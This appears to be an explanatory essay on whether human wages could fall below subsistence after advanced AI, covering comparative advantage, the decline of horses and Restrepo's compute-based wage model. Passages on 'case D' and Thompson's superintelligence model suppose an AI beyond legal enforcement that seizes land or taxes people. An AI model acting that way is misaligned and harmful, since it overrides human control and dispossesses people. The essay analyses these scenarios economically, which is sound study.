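# Whether People Could Pay Their Way After Advanced AI, and Whether Institutions Could Support Them

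## What would it mean for people to be worth less than their upkeep?

Most adults support themselves, and often their families, by selling their work. Economists who study advanced AI have asked whether that could stop being possible. If machines did the same work more cheaply, the most an employer would pay a person might no longer cover food, housing and heat. The discussion usually starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that, with robots where needed, can do every task people do for pay. Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, guessed at about a one in three chance that wages will fall below the survival level within 20 years. He added that people could still live well after such a fall, on dividends, government welfare or charity.

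### Wages, upkeep and rent

In a competitive market, a wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more unit of work. If a bakery makes 900 loaves a day with nine bakers and 960 with ten, the tenth baker adds 60 loaves, and no baker can expect to earn more than the value of 60 loaves, even though average output is 96 loaves per baker. Actual labour markets are less competitive, but most of the growth models in this field assume that wages equal marginal product.

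Upkeep means the food, land, energy and other resources a person needs to live, valued at what others would pay for them. The subsistence wage is the lowest wage that covers a person's upkeep. Human bodies need about the same amount of food in every century, but the price of that food depends on the opportunity cost of the resources used to grow it, which is the value of their best alternative use. When somebody finds a more profitable use for farmland, food becomes more expensive even if nobody eats more.

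Capital is everything made that helps production, including machines, computers and robots. Compute is computing capacity, treated as an input to production. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) describes AGI as making it feasible to do all economically valuable work with compute alone.

The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to wages, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital. A falling labour share does not necessarily mean falling wages. If wages drop from 60% of income to 6% while total income grows twentyfold, the total paid to workers still doubles. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, concludes that full automation would lower the labour share dramatically, but that wages could rise or fall.

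Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in use. Bare land is the standard example, because a field stays where it is even if its owner earns nothing from it.

### Three tests on one acre

"Worth less than one's upkeep" can mean at least three things, each with its own test. The wage test is whether a person's wage covers their upkeep. The income test is whether their whole income covers it, including income from assets and government transfers. The seizure test is whether the person is worth more to an AI than the resources they use.

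Suppose a tenant farmer grows 10 sacks of grain a year on an acre, needs 6 to live and pays 3 in rent, which leaves 1 to spare. An AI firm then offers 20 sacks a year for the acre, perhaps to cover it with solar panels. The soil and the farmer are as productive as before, but the farmer cannot pay 20 sacks in rent from a harvest of 10. Unless the farmer finds other work that brings in 6 sacks, or receives a transfer, they fail both the wage test and the income test.

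A farmer who owns the acre gains instead. Before the offer, the owner kept all 10 sacks, of which 7 were in effect pay for the work and 3 were rent on the land. Now the owner can stop farming, rent out the acre for 20, eat 6 and have 14 left over. The owner's labour on that acre is worth no more than the tenant's, so the owner also fails the wage test, but passes the income test, with more than three times the 6 sacks needed. The 17-sack increase in rent, from 3 to 20, is economic rent, which the owner did nothing to produce.

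Now suppose that some power can take the acre without paying. If it leaves the farmer in place, it can collect at most 4 sacks a year, the harvest minus what the farmer must eat. If it clears the acre, it gets 20. Tenant and owner both fail the seizure test, because a title deed has no force against a power that nobody can bring to court. Moving the farmer elsewhere and feeding them there would pay only if their work in the new place yielded more than 6 sacks. (An AI that cared about the farmer might leave the acre alone anyway. The test covers only what the farmer is worth as a means to something else.)

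Students of famine have used something close to the income test for decades. Amartya Sen argued that the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, was not caused by a shortage of food. *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* (Osmani, 1993) explains the reasoning. Each person has an endowment of everything they legally own, including land, tools, skills, the capacity to work and, in some countries, citizenship of a welfare state. They can turn this endowment into different bundles of goods by producing, trading or claiming transfers. If none of the bundles they can obtain contains enough food, they starve unless someone gives them charity. A fisherman can go hungry because he loses his boat or has a poor catch, but also because the price of fish falls relative to rice, even if he catches as many fish as ever. The tenant has this last problem, since the harvest is intact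 but the terms of exchange have changed. Sen's approach excludes looting and charity, to which nobody has a legal right. It therefore measures whether people can live on what the law secures for them, assuming the law holds.

A country's output per person can rise even while some of its people fail the income test. The economist Bryan Caplan set his doctoral students an exam question about a patented AI that substitutes perfectly for human labour and costs nothing to copy, and posted his answer on Econlib in 2013. While the patent lasts, its holder keeps the price of the AI above zero, so wages fall, but not to zero. When the patent expires, wages drop to zero and output soars. Output per person rises at both stages, but owners of land, capital and other assets end up with all of it. People who have only their labour to sell starve without charity or redistribution. This result depends on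 Caplan's assumption that the AI is a perfect substitute, which rules out customers who prefer a human performer or nurse.

The seizure test differs more fundamentally from the other two because wages and rents are terms of trade and seizure is not. Trade benefits both sides only if each is free to refuse it. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about the standard theory of trade between countries, in which a country that dislikes the terms can supply itself instead. The people of a conquered country cannot do this, and the conqueror decides whether they are better or worse off.

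Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is less pessimistic about conquest. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at almost everything. In one of Thompson's models, a superintelligence that people can neither punish nor escape chooses between taking everything and levying a tax. Taking everything leaves people with less reason to produce next year, so a sufficiently patient AI prefers the tax. On the acre, the AI can take the whole harvest of 10 sacks once and get nothing afterwards, or take 4 sacks every year. It does better with the tax if it values a sack next year at more than 0.6 of a sack today. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient enough.

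In Thompson's models, however, people's value to the AI comes from their output, and the AI gains nothing from the space they occupy. Once the AI can clear the acre and get 20 sacks a year, it does better by clearing than by collecting a tax of 4, however patient it is. If clearing requires a large one-off investment, a patient AI is more willing to make it than an impatient one. Thompson's result is a good reason to doubt that a powerful AI would plunder people whose output it wanted, but it does not cover people who fail the seizure test.

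### Four cases

Which test matters most depends on what AI can do and on who controls it. The possibilities fall into four cases:

- Case A, partial automation: AI does many tasks, but some essential ones still need people.
- Case B, full automation under human ownership: machines can do every task, and people or their governments own the machines.
- Case C, autonomous AI under law: AI systems hold and use resources for their own purposes, but governments can still enforce law on them.
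- Case D, AI beyond enforcement: AI systems are so strong that no human government can compel them.

In case A employers still need people for something, and the open question is how much they will pay. In case B wages may fail to cover upkeep, and whether people live well depends on the income test. The firm that bids 20 sacks for the acre has human owners, so its profits go to people who can spend them on human needs and whom a government can tax. In case C the bidder may have no human owners. It still has to pay for the land, which protects the farmer who owns an acre but not the tenant. A government could, however, tax the bidder to support the tenant.

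Institutions, meaning law, property, markets, taxes, transfers and government, can therefore determine the outcome in cases A to C. In case D, they bind the AI only if it chooses to respect them, and the seizure test becomes the important one.

### Subsistence wages before the Industrial Revolution

For much of history, ordinary wages were not far above upkeep. Farmland was scarce, so as a population grew, each extra worker added less to the harvest and wages fell. Lower wages meant more deaths or fewer births, until the population stopped growing. A better plough or a new crop raised wages for a while, but then more children survived and the gain went to feeding more people. Nineteenth-century writers called this tendency of wages to return to subsistence the "iron law of wages".

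English records are good enough to check how well the law held. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, start from a simple equation for the wage:

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

Here W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how heavily production depends on land. If α were one half, doubling the workforce would cut the wage by about 29%. Between 1300 and 1450 repeated plagues halved England's population, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of workers would have earned more. The economists estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600.

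Productivity growth averaged about 2% per decade after 1600 and about 5% between 1810 and 1860. Steam power also made land less important, because energy no longer had to come from fields and forests. In the equation, A rose and α fell, so population growth no longer dragged wages back as it had before. But the gains were slow to reach workers, and rapid population growth held wages down through the eighteenth century. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) quotes the economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth as saying that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

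The iron law also held only loosely. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and that the population needed more than a century to recover half of its losses from a plague. Wages could stay well above subsistence for generations because people reproduce slowly. The number of AI workers can grow as fast as factories produce hardware, so this delay would not apply to them. Human wages also had a floor, because the workforce shrank when pay fell below subsistence, and pay then recovered. Barnett points out in his article for Epoch AI that with a workforce of machines, the floor is the machines' own running costs, which could be far below the cost of feeding a person.

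### Early statements of the problem

In 1821, David Ricardo considered machines that directly replace labour. The economist Robin Hanson cites him when introducing a growth model first announced in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). In the full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages rise while computers do few jobs. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices, possibly below human subsistence. Income per person can still rise rapidly if humans keep a fixed fraction of capital. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan restates the view he shares with Hanson, that wages sink to subsistence but people consume far more than that because they own much besides their labour. Both men are describing the average person, who owns some land.

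In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) on a world of many competing AIs, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared human workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, and owners sold many of them to meatpackers. Horses held no land and had no claim to transfers, so they had no other way to cover the cost of their feed once their work no longer covered it.

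## Does comparative advantage guarantee a living wage?

Many economists doubt that machines could ever leave people without work, usually because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. David Ricardo set it out in *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). In his example, making a quantity of cloth takes 100 men a year in England or 90 in Portugal, and making a quantity of wine takes 120 men a year in England or 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs less labour for both, but it still gains by making only wine and trading some for English cloth, because wine that took 80 men to make buys cloth that would have taken 90. England gains too, because cloth that took 100 men to make buys wine that would have taken 120.

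### Why the person cooks

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals, and a person can write 1 report or cook 2 meals. In the time it takes to cook one meal, the AI could write 2 reports, while the person could write only half a report. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, even though the AI cooks 25 times as fast.

Both sides gain if a meal trades for more than half a report and less than 2 reports. At a price of 1 report per meal, an hour of cooking earns the person 2 reports, twice what an hour of writing would produce. The AI spends 1.2 minutes writing those 2 reports and gets 2 meals that would have taken it 2.4 minutes to cook. If a meal fetched less than half a report, the person would switch to writing, and if it cost more than 2 reports, the AI would do its own cooking. (When customers want more meals than people can cook, AIs have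 to cook some of them anyway, and the price settles at 2 reports.)

At best, then, the person earns 4 reports an hour, equivalent to 2.4 minutes of the AI's time. Whether that is good pay depends on what AI time is worth.

### Two arguments for optimism

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may one day do every task better than people, but still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs. He compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because his time is limited and an hour spent typing is an hour away from making deals. Smith expects AI time to stay expensive because compute is limited too. However much of it companies build, the world has a finite amount at any moment, and human brains and muscles use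 none of it.

In one of Smith's illustrations, a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour-long appointment, and a human doctor can produce $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would give up $1,000 of value, so the human doctor sees the patient. Smith does not think cheaper AI would change this. He argues that more AI makes society richer, which increases spending and raises the value of AI's best uses. If income per person reached $10 million a year, he suggests, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 to see a doctor.

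The illustration works only if the next unit of compute would also earn $2,000 in engineering. If companies can keep building compute, they will add more until the last unit earns little more than it costs to build and run. An appointment with an AI doctor will then cost about as much as building and running the compute it uses. In Restrepo's growth model, wages similarly converge to the opportunity cost of the compute that could do the same work. Smith responds that compute is hard to build, citing Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But a growing economy can still build more factories, or build older designs, even if the cost per factory rises. Smith accepted this point when Steve Newman, a fellow blogger, raised it.

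In *What About The Horses?*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), who writes the blog Maximum Progress, defends his earlier claim that AGI would not make human labour worthless. He had pointed out that workers have received 50–60% of national income for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over almost everything people did for a living in 1800. When farming was mechanised, for example, food became cheaper, and families spent the savings on clothes and cars that other workers made. He had also pointed out that pay rose even though population growth, cities and global communications exposed the average worker to competition from hundreds of millions more people, many of them more capable. Tabarrok at first credited comparative advantage for this, but he now gives most of the credit to new technology and investment.

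Both parts of the record come from an economy in which machines took over some tasks while people kept doing others (case A), so they are weaker evidence about an economy in which machines can do everything. The extra human competitors also took about twenty years each to raise and train, which gave investment time to catch up.

### What the principle leaves open

Comparative advantage guarantees that people who trade freely do no worse than they could by working alone. If the person in the example has a kitchen and ingredients, they can cook 2 meals an hour without the AI, so no voluntary trade will leave them with less than that.

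Suppose AI time falls to $10 an hour, but kitchens stay scarce enough to keep the price of a meal at $1. Leaving ingredients aside, an AI cooks $50 worth of meals in an hour, so its owner can pay up to $40 to rent a kitchen for that hour. A person cooks $2 worth and cannot pay more than $2. People who rent their kitchens are then outbid, like the tenant farmer who could not match the AI firm's offer for the acre, and they lose the fallback of cooking themselves 2 meals an hour. If they look for work as cooks, no employer will pay them more than 40 cents an hour, the price of the 2.4 minutes of AI time needed to cook the same 2 meals. That wage buys less than half a meal, even though they are still relatively better at cooking than at writing reports.

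In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, his reply to Smith, Newman makes the general point that most jobs use valuable inputs, and an AI may get more out of them than a person would. He also points out that dealing with people takes time, and that explaining a job to somebody can take longer than an AI would need to do it. In the reports-and-meals example, hiring the cook for an hour saves the AI at most 2.4 minutes. If placing the order and checking the food take 3 minutes of AI time, no trade happens at any wage.

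Ricardo's example depended on investors keeping their money at home. He thought most men of property disliked sending their capital abroad and would accept a lower profit in their own country. If capital moved freely, he wrote, English capitalists and consumers in both countries would gain from moving English capital and labour to Portugal and making both the wine and the cloth there. Smith's limit on compute works like the border in Ricardo's example by stopping investors from moving their money out of human work and into more AI. Without such a limit, an investor who can choose between equipping a human cook and buying another AI has no reason to favour the cook.

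### What happened to horses

Most horses lost their work even though they had a comparative advantage over engines in some tasks. Earlier inventions had not put most horses out of work. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on LessWrong, describes how railways cut the number of coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains also created a lot of short-distance haulage to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

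The internal combustion engine could replace horses in nearly all their work. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell to under 2 million by 1924. For the United States, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a report for the Department of Agriculture, shows a slower fall than Bostrom's figures suggest, from almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 to about 6 million in 1952 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. Of the farms that still used horses or mules in 1956, about two-thirds used them on fewer than ten days that year.

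Clark observes that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that this wage would not have paid for the horse's feed. The LessWrong essay gives an example in which a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight in a day, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10. The horse should therefore plough, which frees the tractor to haul an extra 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep for a day, the farmer does better with no horse.

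The cost of feed alone cannot explain the decline, because the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Smith points to the urban land that stables took up and the time people had to spend on horses. The LessWrong essay's author, in the comments under it, also names shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, and accepts that this weakens the analogy. Tractors did not make stables or vets cheaper, whereas AGI could lower the cost of almost everything that labour provides for people. The analogy is strongest for things that labour cannot make more of, such as land.

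### Are people different from horses?

Tabarrok argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were better by about the same factor at every task, whereas AI might do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. Workers with and without degrees are also imperfect substitutes. Economists estimate their elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers replace one group with the other when relative pay changes, at just under 2. For perfect substitutes it would be infinite. When AI is an imperfect substitute for people, having more of it raises what each person can produce, because people free AIs to do the work AIs do best. Tabarrok adds that wages could still fall if AI makes the things people produce so abundant that their prices drop faster than output per person rises.

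Tractors were also imperfect substitutes for horses and mules at first. Early models could plough but could not cultivate between rows of growing crops, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Manufacturers removed these limitations one by one. Imperfect substitution also does not determine how much people are paid. The AI in the reports-and-meals example is an imperfect substitute because it is 100 times as fast as the person at one task and 25 times as fast at the other, yet the person's hour is still worth only 2.4 minutes of AI time.

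Unlike horses, people can also use new tools. Food has become far cheaper, yet farmers still make a living because machinery lets each of them produce much more. Tabarrok expects AI to bring many more inventions of this kind. But investors also have to find it worthwhile to equip people with them. The LessWrong essay describes a model in which investors divide their money between tools for human workers and machines that need no workers. If the tools improve by 1–2% a year and the machines by 10% or more, investors shift their money away from the tools and human labour eventually becomes obsolete. If the tools improve fast enough, people can stay employed at wages above subsistence indefinitely.

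Finally, unlike horses, people own the machines. The extra income from mechanised farming went mostly to goods and services that horses could not supply. Tabarrok expects the owners of AI to spend much of their extra income on things that people can provide, but that depends on what the owners want to buy. He also describes a future in which people live mostly in virtual worlds and spend their money on status goods that only AI can make, and he accepts that wages might then not benefit from the gains.

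The speed at which AI can multiply is a problem for all three arguments. Starting another copy of a program takes minutes if the hardware is available, and Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, notes that the world's supply of compute routinely doubles every few years. A shortage of human nurses can keep their pay high for decades. If AI can do the same work, however, high pay gives companies a reason to add copies until pay falls to the cost of running one more. Tabarrok's arguments are strongest while robots or chips remain scarce, and they weaken as factories produce more of them.

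### Work without a living wage

The dispute is about pay, since neither side claims that people would run out of things to do. Barnett points out that a job can always exist if somebody will accept a low enough wage, and that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 reply to a more optimistic writer, adds that the principle does not determine how many jobs there are or who receives the gains from trade. Tabarrok says that high wages are not guaranteed and that his case is not a mathematical deduction.

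Smith has also narrowed his claim. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he said he had only ever called well-paid work possible, and that one way to get it was through limits that apply to AI but not to humans. He now wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. In Newman's *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a set of emails from March 2024, the two already agreed that there should be plenty of work for people if something naturally limits the number of AIs. If nothing does, governments could cap the energy that goes to data centres, or nationalise natural resources and pay the proceeds to everyone. Without any of these, they thought a potentially large part of the population would become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills across the board. Newman does not expect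 a serious natural limit.

Some people who expect wages to collapse do not expect poverty. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that full automation will probably make most people vastly better off even as their wages fall.

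## What would set wages if machines could do every job?

The cook who competes with AI earns the price of the AI time it would take to cook the same meals. Restrepo works out what happens when this is true of a whole economy, in an October 2025 chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest viewing the chapter as a formal version of the opportunity-cost argument that Noah Smith also relies on. In Restrepo's model, the price of human time is positive but does not keep up with the growth of the economy.

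### People and compute on one scale

The economy in the model needs many kinds of work. The amount of each kind that gets done is

X = L + Q / α

where L is the work people do, Q is the compute devoted to the task, and α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human work. If α is infinite, AI cannot do the task at all. Restrepo assumes that AGI eventually makes α finite for every task, and that the total amount of compute grows without limit. Knowing how to automate a job is therefore separate from having compute to spare for it, and a task can be automatable for years before anybody finds it worth automating.

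For physical work, Restrepo treats Q as a bundle of compute and the energy that machines need. He gives jobs that depend on a human touch a high α, assuming that enough compute would make up for the missing human. In *Discussion*, a published comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. But they also show that the growth results hold without such an extreme assumption, as long as AI can do some set of tasks that lets output grow forever.

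Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work or its value does too. He suggests food and energy production, infrastructure maintenance, logistics, science and national security as examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. His suggested examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics. People might value all of these without regarding a smaller supply as a crisis.

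### Why specialisation breaks down

In the model, AI eventually takes up every bottleneck task, even though Ricardo's principle seems to suggest that it should leave some tasks to people. Compute keeps growing, and output can grow with it, since even spreading compute evenly over every task would raise output. The number of people is fixed, so if they alone did a bottleneck task, it would hold back everything else, and one more unit of it would become more and more valuable. Eventually that unit would be worth more than the α units of compute needed to produce it, and firms would move compute into the task. People might go on doing it, but alongside AI.

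Trade theory allows for this. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's two-country example predicts that at least one country will specialise, but not necessarily both. If Portugal were a thousand times the size of England, English weavers could not clothe it. Portugal would make cloth as well as wine, and its costs would set the price at which the two countries traded. This is the best price the English could hope for, just as 2 reports for a meal was the best price the cook could hope for.

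### The wage as a replacement cost

Suppose an economy has ten people and produces only boxes of fruit. Each box takes an hour of planning and an hour of picking, and orchards are free to anyone who wants them. Without AI, the ten people produce five boxes an hour, or half a box each.

Now AI learns to do both tasks. It needs 1 unit of compute for an hour of planning and 4 for an hour of picking, so a box takes 5 units and each unit is worth 0.2 of a box. A person saves 1 unit of compute an hour by planning and 4 by picking, so all ten people pick. Each saves compute worth 0.8 of a box an hour, which is the hourly wage in a competitive market.

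With 1,000 units of compute, the economy has the equivalent of 1,040 units, counting the 40 that people's work saves, and it produces 208 boxes an hour. With 10,000 units, it produces 2,008 boxes an hour. The wage is 0.8 of a box in both cases, but the labour share falls from 3.8% to 0.4%.

The general result has the same form. Once AI does some of every task, a person who does one unit of a task frees α units of compute, which firms can use anywhere. People then count as additional compute, and since Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), output is proportional to the total:

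Y = A × (Q + α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + …)

A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. In this equation, compute and labour add to output separately, whereas before AGI each could make the other more valuable. Output grows at the same rate as compute, while a worker's wage settles at A times the compute needed to replicate whichever task they can do that takes the most compute.

Supplementary work that is not automated pays less than this. Suppose replicating an hour of a potter's work would take 3 units of compute, worth 0.6 of a box. If customers will pay only 0.5 for another hour of pottery, firms won't use compute for it, and potters will continue to do the work for 0.5. If enough potters retired to push the price above 0.6, firms would start using AI to make pots. According to Restrepo, such work stays human because there are already too many workers to do it, which makes them cheaper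 than the compute.

Fortune (2026) reported that the chapter argues most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo only calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work never will be. He expects work that nobody bothers to automate to offer "continuity but not rising wages".

In an extension of the model, AI also does science, and wages can keep rising. New ideas make each unit of compute more productive, but they become harder to find. If β measures how quickly they become harder to find and compute grows at rate g, technology grows at g/β and output at g + g/β. With β at 2 and compute growing by 10% a year, technology grows by 5% and output by 15%. Restrepo's equation for output implies that production workers' wages grow at the same rate as technology, 5% in this case, because the compute they save also becomes more productive. The labour share still falls towards zero.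 Growth is faster than without automated science, but it is not explosive unless compute growth is.

Restrepo also derives the share of compute that should go to science in the long run, which is g / [βρ + (1 + β)γg]. Here ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If ρ is 2% and γ is 1, the share in this example is about 29%. A society that starts with little science relative to its compute should give science a larger share at first.

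### How much of the world's computation is human?

If wages equal the value of the compute that people's work saves, labour's share of income cannot exceed the human share of all computation. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers together perform about 10^21, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Eight billion people therefore perform 8 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^27 operations a second, more than 99.99% of the total.

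His figure for computers is out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had a combined capacity of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision AI models commonly use, so together the chips perform about 1.5 × 10^22, equivalent to 15,000 to 1.5 million brains. The human share is still at least 99.98%.

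That could change within about a decade. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026), reporting on a Stanford University study, puts the growth of AI computing capacity at 3.3 times a year. At that rate, AI chips would match the combined computing capacity of all human brains between about 2033 and 2037, depending on which estimate of the brain's capacity is right. Five years later, people would provide about a quarter of 1% of the total. If computing capacity ever reached 10^54, the long-run possibility that Restrepo cites, the human share would be less than one part in 10^26.

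The ceiling has little relevance now because it applies only once AI can do every bottleneck task. The growth rate may also not last. Thompson and colleagues point out that annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, and that chipmakers are approaching the limits set by the size of atoms. Without better chips or algorithms, more computing power would require a proportional increase in spending.

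### The price of a brain's worth of compute

The same estimates give a rough idea of what wages would be if AI needed as much computation as a brain. In mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the median advertised price was $3.53. At the transaction price, enough computing power to match a brain would cost $27.40 an hour on the low estimate and $2,740 on the high one.

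A subsistence wage depends on where a person lives and what counts as subsistence. The table uses two poverty lines, each converted to an hourly wage by assuming 2,000 hours of work a year. The federal poverty line for a person living alone in the United States, $15,650 in 2025, comes to about $7.80 an hour. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty, $3 a day, comes to about $0.55 an hour.

| Operations a second in a brain | H100s needed | Rent per hour | Fall in rent needed to reach $7.80 | Fall in rent needed to reach $0.55 |
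|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10 | $27.40 | 3.5-fold | 50-fold |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | $2,740 | 350-fold | 5,000-fold |

If performance per dollar improved by only 8% a year, the smallest of these falls would take about 16 years and the largest more than a century. Restrepo also uses a lower estimate of 10^15 at one point in the chapter. A single H100 would then match a brain, and the wage would already be $2.74 an hour, below the American poverty line.

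A wage in the model depends on both the amount of compute a task takes and the price of compute, and the two can move separately. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, describes how chip rents rose during 2026 while the price of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, fell sharply. He attributes the fall to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of it reflects thinner margins rather than more efficient AI. Over a longer period, though, AI has become much more efficient. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. A similar improvement in the compute needed to run AI would be more than enough to produce the largest fall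 in the table, even if chip rents never changed.

The comparison with a brain is a poor guide to α for a particular job, because AI doesn't have to imitate a brain to do what a person does. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any accountant and uses a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power, but AI might need more computation than a brain for some other tasks. Chip rents also leave out the cost of the robot needed to do a picker's or a nurse's job. And the wage depends on the task that would take AI the most compute, among those that the person can do and somebody wants done. That task's compute needs could be far from the average for everything the person does at work.

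The table also holds the cost of upkeep fixed, although cheap AI would make many goods cheaper. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for both orchard tasks by nine-tenths, to 0.1 units for planning and 0.4 for picking. A picker then saves only a tenth as much compute, but each unit of compute produces ten times as many boxes, so the picker still earns 0.8 of a box. Cheaper AI therefore pushes wages below subsistence only if the price of upkeep doesn't fall along with the price of AI.

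### The no-AI zone

Restrepo proves more generally that the arrival of AGI cannot reduce total wages below their pre-AI level. Suppose a small but representative part of the workforce moves to a zone where people work as they did before AI. With constant returns to scale, they produce as much per person as the old economy did. The rest of the economy loses what they were adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their current wages. Since a competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its people and compute, the move cannot raise total output. The group's wages before the move must therefore have been at least as much as it can produce in the zone.

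The ten pickers do better by staying in the AI economy. If they left and ran an orchard without AI, they would produce 5 boxes an hour, and the AI economy would lose 8 boxes an hour.

The argument depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. If orchards became scarce and growers bid the rent up to 0.6 of a box for each box picked, people in the zone would keep only 2 of their 5 boxes. Staying would not protect people from a fall in pay, because the 0.4 of a box left after rent would have to pay for 5 units of compute, and a picker would earn 0.32 of a box instead of the half box people earned before AI. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails in this case, though he expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy too. He adds in a footnote that wages and rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This is true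 of people as a group, as it was of the tenant and the owner of the acre, but their combined income rose while the tenant could no longer afford to eat.

Even if the condition holds, the guarantee covers the sum of all wages. Workers with a particular skill can lose while others gain more.

It also compares full automation with an economy that has no AI and no compute. Thompson and colleagues consider it "much less assured" that workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation. To see why, suppose AI in the orchard can plan but cannot yet pick, and there are 1,000 units of compute. All ten people pick, and they produce 10 boxes an hour with the help of 10 units of compute. The other 990 units sit idle, so compute is worth nothing and each picker earns a full box. Then AI learns to pick. Output rises from 10 boxes to 208, but the wage falls from 1 box to 0.8. If picking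 took only 1 unit of compute, as planning does, the wage would fall to half a box, which is what people earned before AI.

Moving to a zone that kept the earlier technology would not help them. They could still produce 10 boxes there, but they would need 10 units of compute, which now rent for 0.2 of a box each. That would leave 8 boxes for ten people, the same 0.8 each.

### Gradual and sudden transitions

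The pickers lose a fifth of their pay overnight because compute was already plentiful and only the know-how was missing. Restrepo calls this an algorithm-binding transition. Firms automate a task as soon as AI learns it, and employment in that task drops immediately. While the workers still have other tasks to move to, wages for their skill can jump up or down. When AI learns their last remaining task, their pay always falls, because until then they were the only source of something the economy badly needed. They can earn a large premium just before that, so high wages under partial automation (case A) don't show that wages will stay high under full automation.

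A compute-binding transition is gentler. AI can already do the work, but compute is too scarce to use it everywhere, so firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute. Workers leave each task gradually. Pay for their skill slips while they do, then rises again as growing compute makes their other tasks more valuable. Eventually AI takes on even the task that needs the most compute among those they can do, and after that their pay follows the price of compute. No group's pay drops suddenly, and total wages rise throughout. This result requires that more compute in one part of the economy raises the value of labour in the others.

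Restrepo expects the real path could mix the two, and there is evidence for both. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision systems could already do, which found that paying people to do them would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. A compute-binding transition would look like this. They also cite historical evidence that wages fall when automation takes over the most expert part of a job, which is closer to what happened to the pickers.

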